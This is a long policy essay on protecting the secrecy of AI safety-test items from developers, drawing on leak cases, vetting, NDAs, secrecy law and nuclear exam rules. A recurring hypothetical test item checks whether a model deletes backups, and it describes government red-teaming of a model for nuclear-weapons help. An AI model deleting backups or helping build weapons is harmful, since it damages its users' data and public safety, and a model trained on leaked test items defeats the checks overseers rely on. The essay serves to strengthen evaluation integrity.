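Taste matters only where scorers use judgement. If software checks whether the model deleted the backups, it makes no difference who wrote the training data. It could matter when human experts rate how useful a model's advice on a pathogen would be. Experts who like the style of an answer may rate it as more useful, which would make the model look more dangerous and might therefore work against the developer.

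### The guards who saw their test

Outsiders who check a test can leak it as easily as the people who write it. In July 2012 three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department sent inspectors, who planned to give the site's guards, employees of a private contractor, a written test on security.

The inspectors emailed the test and its answers to officials and contractor managers to check for accuracy. The email was encrypted, but the test was then passed on to the guard force, and an inspector found a copy in a patrol vehicle before the guards took it. That October, the department's inspector general reported that the test had reached the captains, lieutenants and ordinary officers it was meant to examine.

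The case closely resembles AI testing in some ways. A test body may well ask an outside specialist to check an item about network attacks, and the specialist may forward it to a colleague for a second opinion. The guards, however, had an obvious reason to read the test because they were going to take it themselves. A specialist's colleague has less reason to exploit an item, unless that colleague also writes for a developer.

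### What a test body can require of its contractors

*Exclusive contracts* are the strongest protection, because a contractor with no developer clients has nowhere to reuse a test item. They are unrealistic for large data firms, which depend on sales to developers, but may be affordable for individuals. If an expert earns £30,000 a year from writing training material, paying 20 such experts to give it up would cost £600,000, less than 1% of the British institute's annual £66 million. The test body could save money by asking for exclusivity in only one subject, so that a virologist, for example, could still write training questions about statistics.

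If a test body requires contractors to work only for it, the loss of expertise may be a bigger problem than the expense. Working for developers shows experts where current models fail, and a test writer who gives up that work will gradually lose this knowledge. Exclusivity probably makes sense for the few people who write the most dangerous test items or the ones that will be used longest.

A large firm can offer *separate teams* instead, with different staff, managers and file storage for test work and for training material. Banks use similar barriers to keep secrets from passing between divisions, and Bansal and Maini recommend them for AI evaluation. The Goldman Sachs case shows how an employer can undermine a restriction by assigning someone to the client they were supposed to avoid. A test body also can't see someone move from a firm's testing team to its training team, since nobody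 resigns and no online profile changes. The contract should require the firm to name everyone on the test team and report any transfer before it happens.

Using separate teams does not remove a firm's financial interest. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason not to embarrass it, however well its staff keep secrets. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion between test makers and model makers among the weaknesses of current AI evaluation, and notes that a test can end up favouring a particular model without anyone intending it.

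*Disclosure of other clients* takes little effort and makes every other rule easier to apply. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties to developers. But a developer's contract may forbid a supplier from naming it, as OpenAI's contract with Epoch did. A test body should therefore ask before signing whether any agreement limits what the supplier can disclose, and choose another supplier if one does. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* suggested getting round such clauses by asking the organisation direct questions that it could answer with "yes", "no" or "can't reply", the last of which would suggest that the supplier has something to hide.

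A freelancer's disclosure has to identify the final customer. A virologist might truthfully declare that she writes questions for a data firm without knowing which developer buys them. The test body would then need to ask the data firm, or assume that any developer might be the buyer.

*Limits on reusing writers* are a cheaper alternative to exclusivity. The test body could bar contractors from writing training material in the same subject until it has retired the items they wrote. It could also rotate writers, so that no contractor contributes to a form for more than a year or two. But with rotation, more people learn the method and the number of former writers grows faster. If the item bank is small, a few trusted writers may be safer than a series of new ones.

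Finally, *the rules must pass down to subcontractors*. A firm that signs a strict contract may hire a smaller firm to write the test items, and that firm may use freelancers who have signed a much weaker contract or none. The contract should name each person who may see the items and forbid further sharing without the test body's written consent. With such a contract, the managers at Y-12 would at least have known that checking a test did not entitle them to forward it.

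Whatever other terms it agrees to, the test body should own the test items outright and require contractors to delete their copies. Epoch wrote the FrontierMath problems but did not own them, so it had to ask OpenAI before sharing them. The virologist will still remember her failed experiment, but the test body can reduce the chance of accidental reuse by having software compare a supplier's test items with the training material it sells to developers. The supplier would have to run the comparison itself, since developers are unlikely to let a test body read what they have bought.

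### The EU's rules for its scientific panel

The European Union has written rules of this kind for outside experts. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a panel of 60, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and how to evaluate them, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The Commission says most of them work in academia and the rest in the public sector, independent research or civil society.

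Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts from being employed by an AI provider, or having a contractual relationship with one that could affect their independence, throughout their two-year, renewable term. Experts serve in a personal capacity and cannot delegate their work, which rules out the kind of forwarding that happened at Y-12. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close family. They must update these declarations when their circumstances change, and the Commission publishes them. Experts also sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it.

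The application form is more detailed than the rule. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) requires applicants to disclose jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, as well as current investments of more than €10,000, or 5% of the voting rights, in any one company with an interest in the field. Disclosing an interest doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant, but if officials find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or exclude the expert from particular discussions, drafts and votes.

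The form matters because the rule has a gap for contractors. Article 10 covers a contract with a provider, but an expert employed by a data firm has a contract with that firm, even if all its customers are developers. The Commission would learn of the job from the declaration and could act on it, but would have to use its judgement because the ban might not apply.

The regulation also limits who may see information that the AI Office obtains from a developer at the panel's request. Only the experts assigned to that task may see it, normally one lead author and two contributors. Each expert who requests it must first state in writing how they will use and protect it. This limit is meant to protect the developer's secrets, but a test body could apply the same limit to its own test items, so that three outside experts would know them instead of 60.

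The ban on working for developers lasts only as long as the term of office. An expert who helped design an evaluation could sign a contract with a developer the day after leaving the panel, and the Commission would then rely on the duty of confidentiality.

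## Vetting and security clearance

The European Commission relies mainly on what its outside experts declare about themselves. Britain and the United States can also have government investigators look into a tester's past. A *security clearance* is a government's decision, after background checks, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. Holders also need a work reason to see each document.

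Classifying a document means formally deciding that its release would harm national security, and is separate from clearing a person. A clearance alone does little to protect a test item that isn't classified.

### What the checks examine

The British government's guide *National security vetting* describes four main levels. Each adds checks to the one before.

| Level | What it gives access to | Checks added |
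|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material, the lowest tier | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Material useful to terrorists, some sensitive sites | Security questionnaire, employer's records, spent convictions, Security Service (MI5) records |
| Security Check (SC) | SECRET material regularly, TOP SECRET occasionally under supervision | Credit and financial history |
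| Developed Vetting (DV) | TOP SECRET material regularly | Full review of finances, detailed interview, interviews with referees |

The baseline check is not formally a clearance. Departments must review a CTC or SC at least every ten years and a DV every seven, with shorter limits for some contractors.

The American clearance levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some Top Secret holders also have access to *sensitive compartmented information* (SCI), which includes much of the material from intelligence sources and has its own access controls. Investigators may interview an applicant's family, friends, colleagues and neighbours. Officials then consider matters such as loyalty, foreign ties, debts, drug use and criminal record. Automated record checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance, and have largely replaced the reinvestigations once done every few years.

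### What the two test bodies ask for

Some roles at the AI Security Institute need no national security vetting, according to its *Careers* page. The institute's general minimum is the baseline check, with a strong preference for people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC). *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advertisement from August 2026, requires Security Check (SC) clearance. *Research Scientist*, an undated advertisement for the chemistry and biology team, requires Developed Vetting (DV). The successful applicant would help define the capability thresholds that indicate increased risk. They would also oversee the team's collaborations with developers, so even the most heavily vetted staff can have regular contact with the companies most likely to hire them.

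The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Developed vetting (DV) is largely restricted to UK nationals and usually requires ten years' UK residence. Security check (SC) clearance requires at least two years of recent UK residence according to the careers page, but five according to the cyber advertisement. An engineer who has just moved from San Francisco could therefore write secret test items for years before qualifying for more than the baseline check.

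CAISSI employs only US citizens. A NIST advertisement for a cyber specialist there, published under the centre's earlier name, required applicants to hold a current Top Secret clearance with SCI access. An advertisement for a similar post in chemistry and biology, copied on the job board Weekday, had the same requirement and asked for experience in developing test questions and scoring rubrics. NIST listed no clearance requirement when it advertised for a scientist to study AI systems in everyday use. Both that post and the cyber post required a drug test and an annual confidential report on the person's finances.

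The stated reason for requiring clearance in both advertisements was that the job needed immediate access to classified intelligence. The requirement therefore depends on what evaluators read, and the test items they write may not be classified.

### Duties that continue after the job

Before seeing classified information, Americans sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement with the government. When they leave their jobs, they return all classified material and attend a debriefing, where a security officer reminds them of their duties and they sign an acknowledgement. People with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) sign a second agreement, which requires them to submit writing that may draw on such material for government review before they publish it. A former cyber evaluator might have to submit a blog post about AI-assisted hacking, but the review would not catch what they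 told a new colleague in conversation.

Criminal law supports these agreements. An American who knowingly takes classified documents home to keep can go to prison for up to five years, even if they never show them to anyone. British staff who leave must also return official material, and the Official Secrets Acts still bind them, whether or not they held a clearance.

The lifelong agreement that American clearance holders sign covers only classified information. Suppose an evaluator with a Top Secret clearance writes the item about deleting backups on an ordinary office computer, then joins a developer and describes it to her new team. She has not broken that agreement, so the test body would have to rely on her employment contract or on wider secrecy law. If she had based the item on an intelligence report about how foreign hackers hide in a network, it would be classified, and describing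 it could be a crime even if her new colleagues also held clearances, because they would not need to know it for their work.

### The nuclear agency's tests

The clearest example of testing AI with information that was already classified comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing such weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. A test question containing a weapon secret is therefore classified automatically.

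Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to see whether it could help people develop nuclear weapons. The trial was due to continue until February 2025 with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Running the model there let the agency ask about classified matters without sending the questions to Anthropic's ordinary computers.

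After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began developing protections together, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes the resulting program, which flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons using a list of warning signs that the NNSA supplied. Its developers tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, and the agency checked whether it had judged them correctly. The program now runs on conversations with Claude. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with other developers, so the list presumably contains no weapon secrets.

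Another test body could also keep its questions secret while telling the developer what kind of behaviour to prevent. But the nuclear secrets were decades older than the tests, and the government protects them mainly from foreign states and terrorists. Most AI test items are new, and test bodies hide them mainly from developers, which is a much weaker reason to classify them.

### Whether an ordinary test item can be classified

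Outside the nuclear field, the main American rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. It sets four conditions:

1. An official with the authority to classify information makes the decision.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government.
3. It concerns a listed subject, such as intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, or scientific matters relating to national security.
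4. The official can identify or describe damage to national security that its release could reasonably be expected to cause.

If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the information unclassified.

The item about deleting backups meets the second condition and perhaps the third, but it probably fails the fourth, because one item on a 100-item form can move the score by only a point and its contents would be useless to an enemy. An official could still argue that a leak would help a dangerous model pass and that the model would later do harm. The order also forbids classifying information to hide mistakes, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that doesn't need protection, and making former staff less useful to a developer is not a valid reason either.

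An item bank might qualify for classification even if its individual items do not. The order allows officials to classify a collection that reveals a connection its parts do not reveal separately. For example, a bank of cyberattack tasks might show which weaknesses in American networks the government worries about most.

The table applies these rules to some of the material an American test body might hold. Its entries are interpretations of the law, and an official could decide differently.

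| Material | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Question containing nuclear weapon design secrets | Classified from the start |
| Cyber task based on a classified intelligence report | Classified, because it repeats classified information |
| Hard virology question based on published papers | Unclassified alone, but possibly classified as part of a collection |
| Item about deleting backups | Unclassified |
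| Rule that the best of five attempts counts | Unclassified |

Method knowledge is mostly of the last kind, so classification would usually miss the knowledge that stays useful longest.

British government policy is to classify information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET according to how much harm a leak could do. Most ordinary test items would probably be OFFICIAL. But departments can ask for Security Check (SC) clearance from someone who never handles SECRET papers if that person could do as much damage in another way. The institute could try to use this rule to vet a tester who knows most of the item bank.

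### What classification would do to outside review

Only people with a security clearance and a work reason to see it could check a classified test. That would exclude most academics and many of the British institute's foreign staff. Fewer people could then notice if a scorer wrongly failed models that asked permission by phone instead of by email. The developer's engineers would also need clearances to read the transcripts and dispute a result. The test body couldn't publish an old item for study until the government had declassified it.

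Ordinary confidentiality can already prevent much of this scrutiny. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the start of August but still had not released it. CBS does not describe the framework as classified, yet outsiders could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Companies also don't have to say whether they took part.

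A test body with classified items could appoint a few outsiders with security clearances to check those items, and publish unclassified examples that use the same scorer. The outsiders would need to be able to tell the public that a test was badly made without revealing its contents. Otherwise, the public would have to rely on the test body's own judgment of its tests.

### Clearance as a control on job moves

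Clearance rules are best at stopping people from taking files. If the PCAOB's inspection plans had been classified, Sweet would have committed a crime just by moving them to his own hard drive, and the secure computers used for classified work might have stopped him. The rules would have been less likely to stop Wada, who leaked by phone and had allegedly ignored a warning of criminal penalties.

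Vetting probably would not have screened either man out. Vetters look for disloyalty, money troubles, and secrets that could expose a person to blackmail. Wada was angry about a promotion and wanted to work at KPMG, neither of which would appear in a credit report or a criminal record. Leaving for a better-paid job is legal, and someone about to earn several times their government salary may look like a smaller financial risk.

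A clearance can make it easier for staff to leave. When a vetted worker changes jobs within the US Department of War, the new organisation accepts the earlier vetting in about two days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the federal government. The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled in the department's continuous vetting, and describes fierce competition for cleared workers.

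Developers also employ staff with security clearances. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI researchers with clearances would review uses of its models in nuclear security work. A former tester could join such a team and keep their clearance. They still could not lawfully share a classified test item with colleagues who did not need it for their work, but the test body would have little chance of finding out if they did. Someone whose new job depends on a clearance does have a lot to lose by breaking the rules. Losing a clearance would matter little to a tester who leaves to train commercial models, since that job does not require one.

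### The wait for a clearance

LawAI, a legal research organisation, studied how the US government could bring in AI experts during an emergency. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), it reported that a Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with SCI access generally takes at least six months, and often closer to a year or more. Even the faster federal hiring methods routinely take three to six months, some of which may overlap with the vetting.

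Official figures are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows that the fastest 90% of cases in early 2026 took an average of 148 days in the category that includes Top Secret and 85 days in the one that includes Secret, against targets of 75 and 40. For contractors' staff, ClearanceJobs reports averages of 243 and 197 days across all cases. The official figures may also be unreliable. *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruiter's blog, reports that government auditors found errors in 36 of 42 earlier figures they checked.

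The British targets for completing clearances were 25 days for a CTC or SC and 95 for a DV, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). The share of DV cases meeting the target rose from 7% in April 2022 to 54% in November. In *Defence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis said that the vetting service was meeting its targets but declined to give detailed times, so outsiders can't easily check whether the improvement has lasted.

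These delays matter more for a tour of duty than for a career. Someone who joined for two years and waited 148 to 243 days for a clearance would spend a fifth to a third of that time without full access. CAISSI can avoid the wait by requiring applicants to hold a current clearance, but that excludes most people who have spent their careers at universities or AI companies. LawAI also notes that the citizenship requirement excludes many AI experts working in America, and that the rules on past drug use may discourage others, especially in Silicon Valley. The Performance Accountability Council accepts that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting process.

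The council estimates that about 80% of American recruits start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision. That check recently took an average of 24 days for the highest-risk posts. A test body could have new staff write unclassified test items while they wait for full access, but they would spend those months learning the items that a clearance protects least.

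## Confidentiality agreements and secrecy law after departure

Most test items are unclassified, so a test body's main legal protection when a tester resigns is a non-disclosure agreement. Several laws also require public staff to keep information secret even if they have signed no agreement, but these laws cover less than a test body might expect.

### Writing an agreement that a court can enforce

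An NDA that covers everything a tester learned at work is hard to enforce. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeal court held that an investment firm's confidentiality terms were void because they were so broad that they effectively barred a trader from his profession. Many of the leading AI developers are in California, so a test body should expect former staff to raise the same objection.

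A better agreement names each class of secret and gives it its own end date. The entries below are suggestions.

| Class | Example | Duty ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The simulated file server with the note about backups | The test body retires the item and its close variants |
| Scoring rules | The scorer checks only that the model sent a message | No current test uses that scorer |
| Thresholds | The 20% limit | The test body replaces or publishes the limit |
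| Unpublished methods | Only the best of five attempts counts | The test body publishes the method, or three years pass |

Courts are more willing to enforce a long duty of confidentiality when it covers a specific secret than when it covers general working knowledge, and courts in some American states have refused to enforce confidentiality terms with no time limit. Former staff can't tell when the test body retires an item, so the test body has to send them the ID numbers of retired items from time to time.

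The agreement should forbid use as well as disclosure. A former tester who joins a developer and writes its training tasks herself can draw on every item she remembers without telling anyone what was in the test. A clause might read:

> The tester will not disclose the listed material without the test body's written consent, or use it to write, choose or revise training data, practice tasks or scoring rules for an AI model.

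"The listed material" can refer to the item numbers in the tester's exposure record. She should read and sign the record before leaving, but not take a copy.

She should also return or delete everything she holds, including notebooks, files in personal cloud accounts and old chatbot conversations. Having to sign a statement that nothing remains will prompt an honest person to check for anything she has forgotten, though it won't stop someone like Sweet.

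Enforcement is difficult even with a good contract. A court can order a leaver to stop using a test item, but only if the test body finds out that she is using it. The body's losses are also hard to value because it sells nothing. The contract could set in advance the sum she would owe for a breach, based on the cost of replacing the items. If each item cost £2,000 to write and check, replacing 80 would cost £160,000, slightly more than a year's pay at the top of the British institute's ordinary scale. Courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is in proportion to the interest it protects, and a developer that badly wanted the items could pay it for her.

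### Confidential information and general skill

English and American law let people take their skill and experience to a new job. The leading English case is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). Fowler had managed sales for a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He left, started a competing business, and used what he knew about the company's customers, routes and prices. The company sued him and lost.

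The Court of Appeal held that after a job ends, the implied duty of secrecy covers only trade secrets and similarly confidential information. To decide what qualifies, a judge considers the kind of job, the kind of information, whether the employer made clear that the information was secret, and whether it can easily be separated from what the employee is free to use.

A test item fits these criteria well because it is a distinct piece of work that the test body can mark as secret. So does a threshold, which is just a number. A tester's sense of which office tasks catch careless models fits them poorly, because she can't separate it from her general ability to write good tests.

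The American case of *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960) raises a problem for item writers in particular. Greenberg, the chief chemist at a company that made cleaning products, worked out many of its formulas himself. When he joined another firm and used them there, his old employer sued. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court sided with Greenberg because he had developed the formulas with his own skill, rather than receiving them from the company in confidence, and had signed no agreement restricting their use.

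A tester who invents items is in much the same position as Greenberg. The test body should therefore have her agree in writing, before she starts, that it owns whatever she writes and that the items are confidential from the moment she creates them.

An agreement gives less protection to knowledge of test methods. The rule that only the best of five attempts counts is specific enough to protect if the test body has told staff that it is secret. But most method knowledge is a mixture of such rules, published tools such as Inspect, and judgement built up over years. In *Faccenda*, the Court of Appeal doubted that even an express contract could protect information that fell short of a trade secret, and later judges have disagreed about this. A test body should assume that staff who leave can lawfully use most of what they know about its methods.

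### Leaving room for whistleblowers

A tester may need to break confidentiality for a good reason, for instance to report that managers changed a threshold after seeing a model's score. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Protected disclosures include reports of a crime or a danger to health and safety, if the worker reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. A disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime.

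American agencies may not enforce an NDA on their staff unless it contains a set statement preserving the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, among others. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. EU officials must report serious wrongdoing internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office, and in some circumstances can report it to the heads of other EU institutions.

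A whistleblower rarely needs to publish the test items. The NDA can allow her to give complete items to a named authority, such as an inspector general, and to describe the problem to others in general terms. It should also specify that an AI developer does not count as such an authority. Otherwise, someone who leaves to join a developer could describe a secret scoring rule to her new employer and claim she was reporting a faulty test.

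These exceptions matter especially at CAISSI, which no longer publishes its assessments. If its managers ignored a dangerous result, outsiders would be unlikely to learn about it except from staff.

### Duties that apply without a contract

The main statutory duties vary in whom they cover and in what happens to someone who breaks them.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it protects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
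| US Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905 | Federal officers and employees | Mainly the secrets of private people and firms | Up to one year in prison, a fine, and removal from office |
| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Present and former Crown servants and government contractors | Listed subjects, including intelligence, defence and crime | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| UK Civil Service Code | Present and former civil servants | Official information | Discipline while employed, possible civil claim afterwards |
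| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act | Information obtained in that work | None of its own for individuals |
| EU Staff Regulations, Article 17 | Present and former EU officials, and most other EU staff by extension | Information received in the line of duty and not yet public | Discipline up to dismissal, or a temporary cut to a former official's pension |

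The U.S. statute covers the trade secrets, processes and operations of "any person, firm, partnership, corporation, or association", and a government test body isn't obviously any of these. It therefore protects what a developer tells CAISI about its model better than it protects CAISI's own test questions.

The other gap concerns former staff. Section 1905 applies to someone "being an officer or employee" of the United States, while the census secrecy law, *13 USC 214*, applies to anyone "being or having been" on the staff and allows up to five years in prison. Read literally, section 1905 would punish a tester who described a developer's secrets on her last day but not one who did so the next day. A court might read it differently, but a test body shouldn't count on that.

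Britain's Official Secrets Act still applies to people after they leave, but it doesn't protect most test items. Its main offences concern subjects such as defence, intelligence and international relations, and ordinary staff generally commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging. The Act also covers information whose release is likely to result in a crime, which might include a cyber item containing a working attack but would not include the item about deleting backups. To keep that item secret, the institute would have to rely on the Civil Service Code, which still bars former officials from disclosing official information without permission. The code carries no criminal penalty, and an English court would normally stop a former official from speaking only if the public body showed that secrecy served the public interest.

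Article 78 of the EU AI Act is broader. It requires confidentiality partly to protect the Act's effective implementation, including inspections, investigations and audits, and this would include the AI Office's own tests. It also applies to outside contractors. But it refers to information that people "obtained" in their work, so a contractor could argue that it does not cover a test item she invented.

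The pension penalty in the Staff Regulations gives the Commission some leverage over a retired official, but it would matter little to a 32-year-old who left to join an AI developer after two years and won't draw a pension for decades.

None of these laws clearly covers a former staff member who uses a secret without revealing it, which is a good reason to ban such use in the contract.

### When a government secret isn't property

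American prosecutors in the KPMG case relied mostly on *wire fraud*, the crime of using electronic communications in a dishonest scheme to obtain money or property. Section 1905 would have been little help, because the PCAOB is legally a private body and its staff are not federal employees. To prove wire fraud, the prosecutors had to show that a secret list of inspections was property, and three later cases made that much harder to show.

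The first was *Kelly v. United States* (2020). Officials in New Jersey closed two of the three lanes leading from the town of Fort Lee onto the George Washington Bridge to punish the town's mayor for not endorsing their governor. The Supreme Court threw out their fraud convictions because they had abused a regulatory power but had not aimed to obtain the bridge or the labour of its staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Applies Supreme Court Decision* (2023) explains that property must be an object of the fraud, not just an incidental part of it.

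The next case was closer to a leaked test. David Blaszczak, a former employee of the agency that runs Medicare, worked as a consultant to hedge funds. Like Sweet and Bansal, he had a source who still worked at his old agency. The source told him about planned changes to the rates Medicare would pay for treatments, and the funds bet against companies that would lose money from the changes. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the plans were neither "property" nor a "thing of value" to the agency. The agency sold nothing, and could still change or postpone its plans after the leak.

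The court also described the case of an employee of the regulator that insures bank deposits, who had taken paper and electronic copies of secret plans for winding up four banks in a crisis. Prosecutors had charged her with stealing government property but dropped the case, even though she had taken the documents themselves. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to the same kind of theft in 2015, but prosecutors in New York would probably struggle to bring that charge today.

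In *Ciminelli v. United States*, prosecutors argued that a construction executive who had helped rig the bidding for state-funded projects had deprived the victim of information it needed to make a good decision. The Supreme Court unanimously held in May 2023 that this kind of information is not property either. The ruling would make it hard to charge a developer with fraud just for deceiving a test body about how dangerous its model was.

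An English court reached a similar result much earlier, in *Oxford v Moss* (1979). A university student had got hold of an exam paper before the exam, intending to read it and return it. The court held that he could not be guilty of stealing the information in it, because confidential information was not property under the Theft Act.

An American prosecutor could try to distinguish a test item from a planned Medicare rate. A leaked item has lost much of its use, whereas the agency could still use or change its planned rate after the leak. Items also cost money to write, and contractors sell similar questions to developers. But the PCAOB had spent money on its inspection lists too, and prosecutors eventually conceded that this spending wasn't enough.

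The argument might work better for test items that a data firm still owned when they leaked. Courts have long accepted that a business's confidential information can be property, but the Second Circuit narrowed this in 2025. In a case about a former employee of a trading platform, it required the information to have "commercial value" to the company, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A data firm whose business is selling test items could probably show that they have such value.

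### What happened to the KPMG convictions

*Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announces the convictions of Middendorf and Wada in the KPMG case, but those convictions no longer stand.

Middendorf and Wada went on trial in February 2019. On 11 March the jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of every wire fraud charge. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

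The appeal waited for the outcome of the Blaszczak case. On 31 July 2023, prosecutors asked to drop the charges. In their filing, the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, they conceded that the trial evidence had not shown the inspection lists to be property, because the lists were valuable only for the PCAOB's use of its regulatory power. On 5 December, the court agreed to send the case back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023).

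None of the six defendants now has a conviction from the case. On 16 January 2024 the trial court cancelled Britt's guilty plea. Its order, S.D.N.Y.'s *United States v. Middendorf* (2024), records that prosecutors had already dismissed the indictments of Middendorf and Wada. The court also cancelled the convictions of Sweet, Whittle and Holder. Holder had already served her eight-month sentence by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

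The criminal case ended because of the legal meaning of property. No court found that the leaks hadn't happened, and KPMG's admissions to the SEC still stand. BTW Media, a trade publication, notes that the SEC's professional sanctions came from separate proceedings with different rules, so the end of the criminal case does not automatically undo them.

Prosecutors can still charge conspiracy to defraud the United States, which doesn't require property, and they maintained in the Blaszczak case that this part of the law survived *Kelly*. But the charge requires an agreement between at least two people, and the jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also expressly make such leaks a crime. Until it does, a test body should write its NDAs assuming that a former staff member who describes an unclassified item to a developer may not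 be committing any federal crime.

### The reactor-operator exam agreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects its exams for prospective nuclear reactor operators by restricting what anyone who knows the exam may do, as well as what they may say. A power plant may write the exam for its own candidates, subject to the NRC's approval, so the people who know the questions can work in the same building as the candidates. They are often the plant's best instructors.

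Before learning any details of the exam, each of these employees or contractors signs the NRC's *Examination Security Agreement*. They promise not to knowingly reveal any of those details to unauthorised people. They also promise not to "instruct, evaluate, or provide performance feedback" to the candidates until the exam is over, except as the form or the NRC specifically allows. They must report any sign of a leak immediately. After the exam, they sign again to confirm that, to the best of their knowledge, they kept both promises. If someone breaks the agreement, the NRC can cancel the exam and take action against the person, the plant or both.

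The NRC's rules specify what counts as instruction. Someone who knows the exam may not coach candidates, sign off their practical training or grade their quizzes. They may operate the training simulator if they don't choose the exercises or give feedback, and a manager may still talk to a candidate about bad behaviour in class. The rules also forbid hints, so an instructor may not tell candidates which of two question banks to study, or even that one exam will not overlap with another.

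Nuclear plants have complained that they need too many staff, because an instructor who helps write the exam can't teach the candidates. In the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), one plant asked whether it could let such instructors teach anyway and rely on their promise of secrecy, backed by the law. The NRC kept the general rule but allows some flexibility in unusual cases. Another plant asked whether it could give the same practical tasks on consecutive days if the first group of candidates signed a confidentiality agreement. The NRC refused this too, because it considered a ban on reuse the most effective protection.

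The NRC's own examiners do not sign the form. The NRC explains that the form is mainly meant to prevent accidental leaks and that its examiners rarely deal with candidates outside the exam. The NRC also doesn't expect plants to defend their exams against deliberate hacking. The form is therefore designed for a helpful instructor who might unconsciously spend longer on a topic that is on the exam, and much less for someone like Sweet.

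### A ban on roles for AI testers

Training a model is the AI testing equivalent of instructing the candidates. A similar agreement would forbid anyone who knew current test items from writing or choosing training data, designing rewards, or running practice tests for a model in the subject those items cover. They could still work on a developer's billing system or network security, or on training in a subject where they had seen no items.

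The NRC's arrangement most closely matches the case of someone who works for both sides at once, such as the virologist with two clients. Her accidental reuse of an item is the kind of mistake the NRC's form is supposed to prevent. The ban would also suit staff seconded from a developer and former staff who still advise the test body.

The ban also has an advantage over an NDA when people leave to work for a developer. The test body has almost no way to find out what a former tester said in a meeting, but the developer can easily check whether she works on the team that trains its models for cyber tasks. The developer would not have to decide which of her ideas came from the test and which from her general skill, so the ban would protect some of the method knowledge that an NDA can't.

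The first of two difficulties is how long the ban would have to last. A reactor exam is over within weeks or months, but an AI test body may use the same item for years. A three-year ban on the work a person does best is close to a ban on taking the job, and California law may well treat it as one. The test body could shorten the ban by replacing the items a leaver has seen. If it replaced them within six months, it would not need the ban after that to protect those items, though the leaver would still know its methods.

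The second difficulty is that the British and American test bodies lack the NRC's power to refuse to license a plant's operators. They depend on developers' goodwill, so they would have to include the ban in their testing agreements with the developers. Before each test, the developer could name any former testers on its staff, describe their current work, and certify that none of them had trained the model in a subject where they knew the test items. BTW Media suggests similar records for audit firms that hire former regulators, with written instructions about the old employer's information, restricted assignments and regular certifications. It adds that the managers who benefit from a hire should not be able to waive the rules alone.

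In the United States, such a certificate would also help with the property problem. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important to its work is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, whether or not property is involved. A developer's manager who signed a false certificate for CAISSI would risk prosecution for the lie, even if the leak behind it was not a crime.

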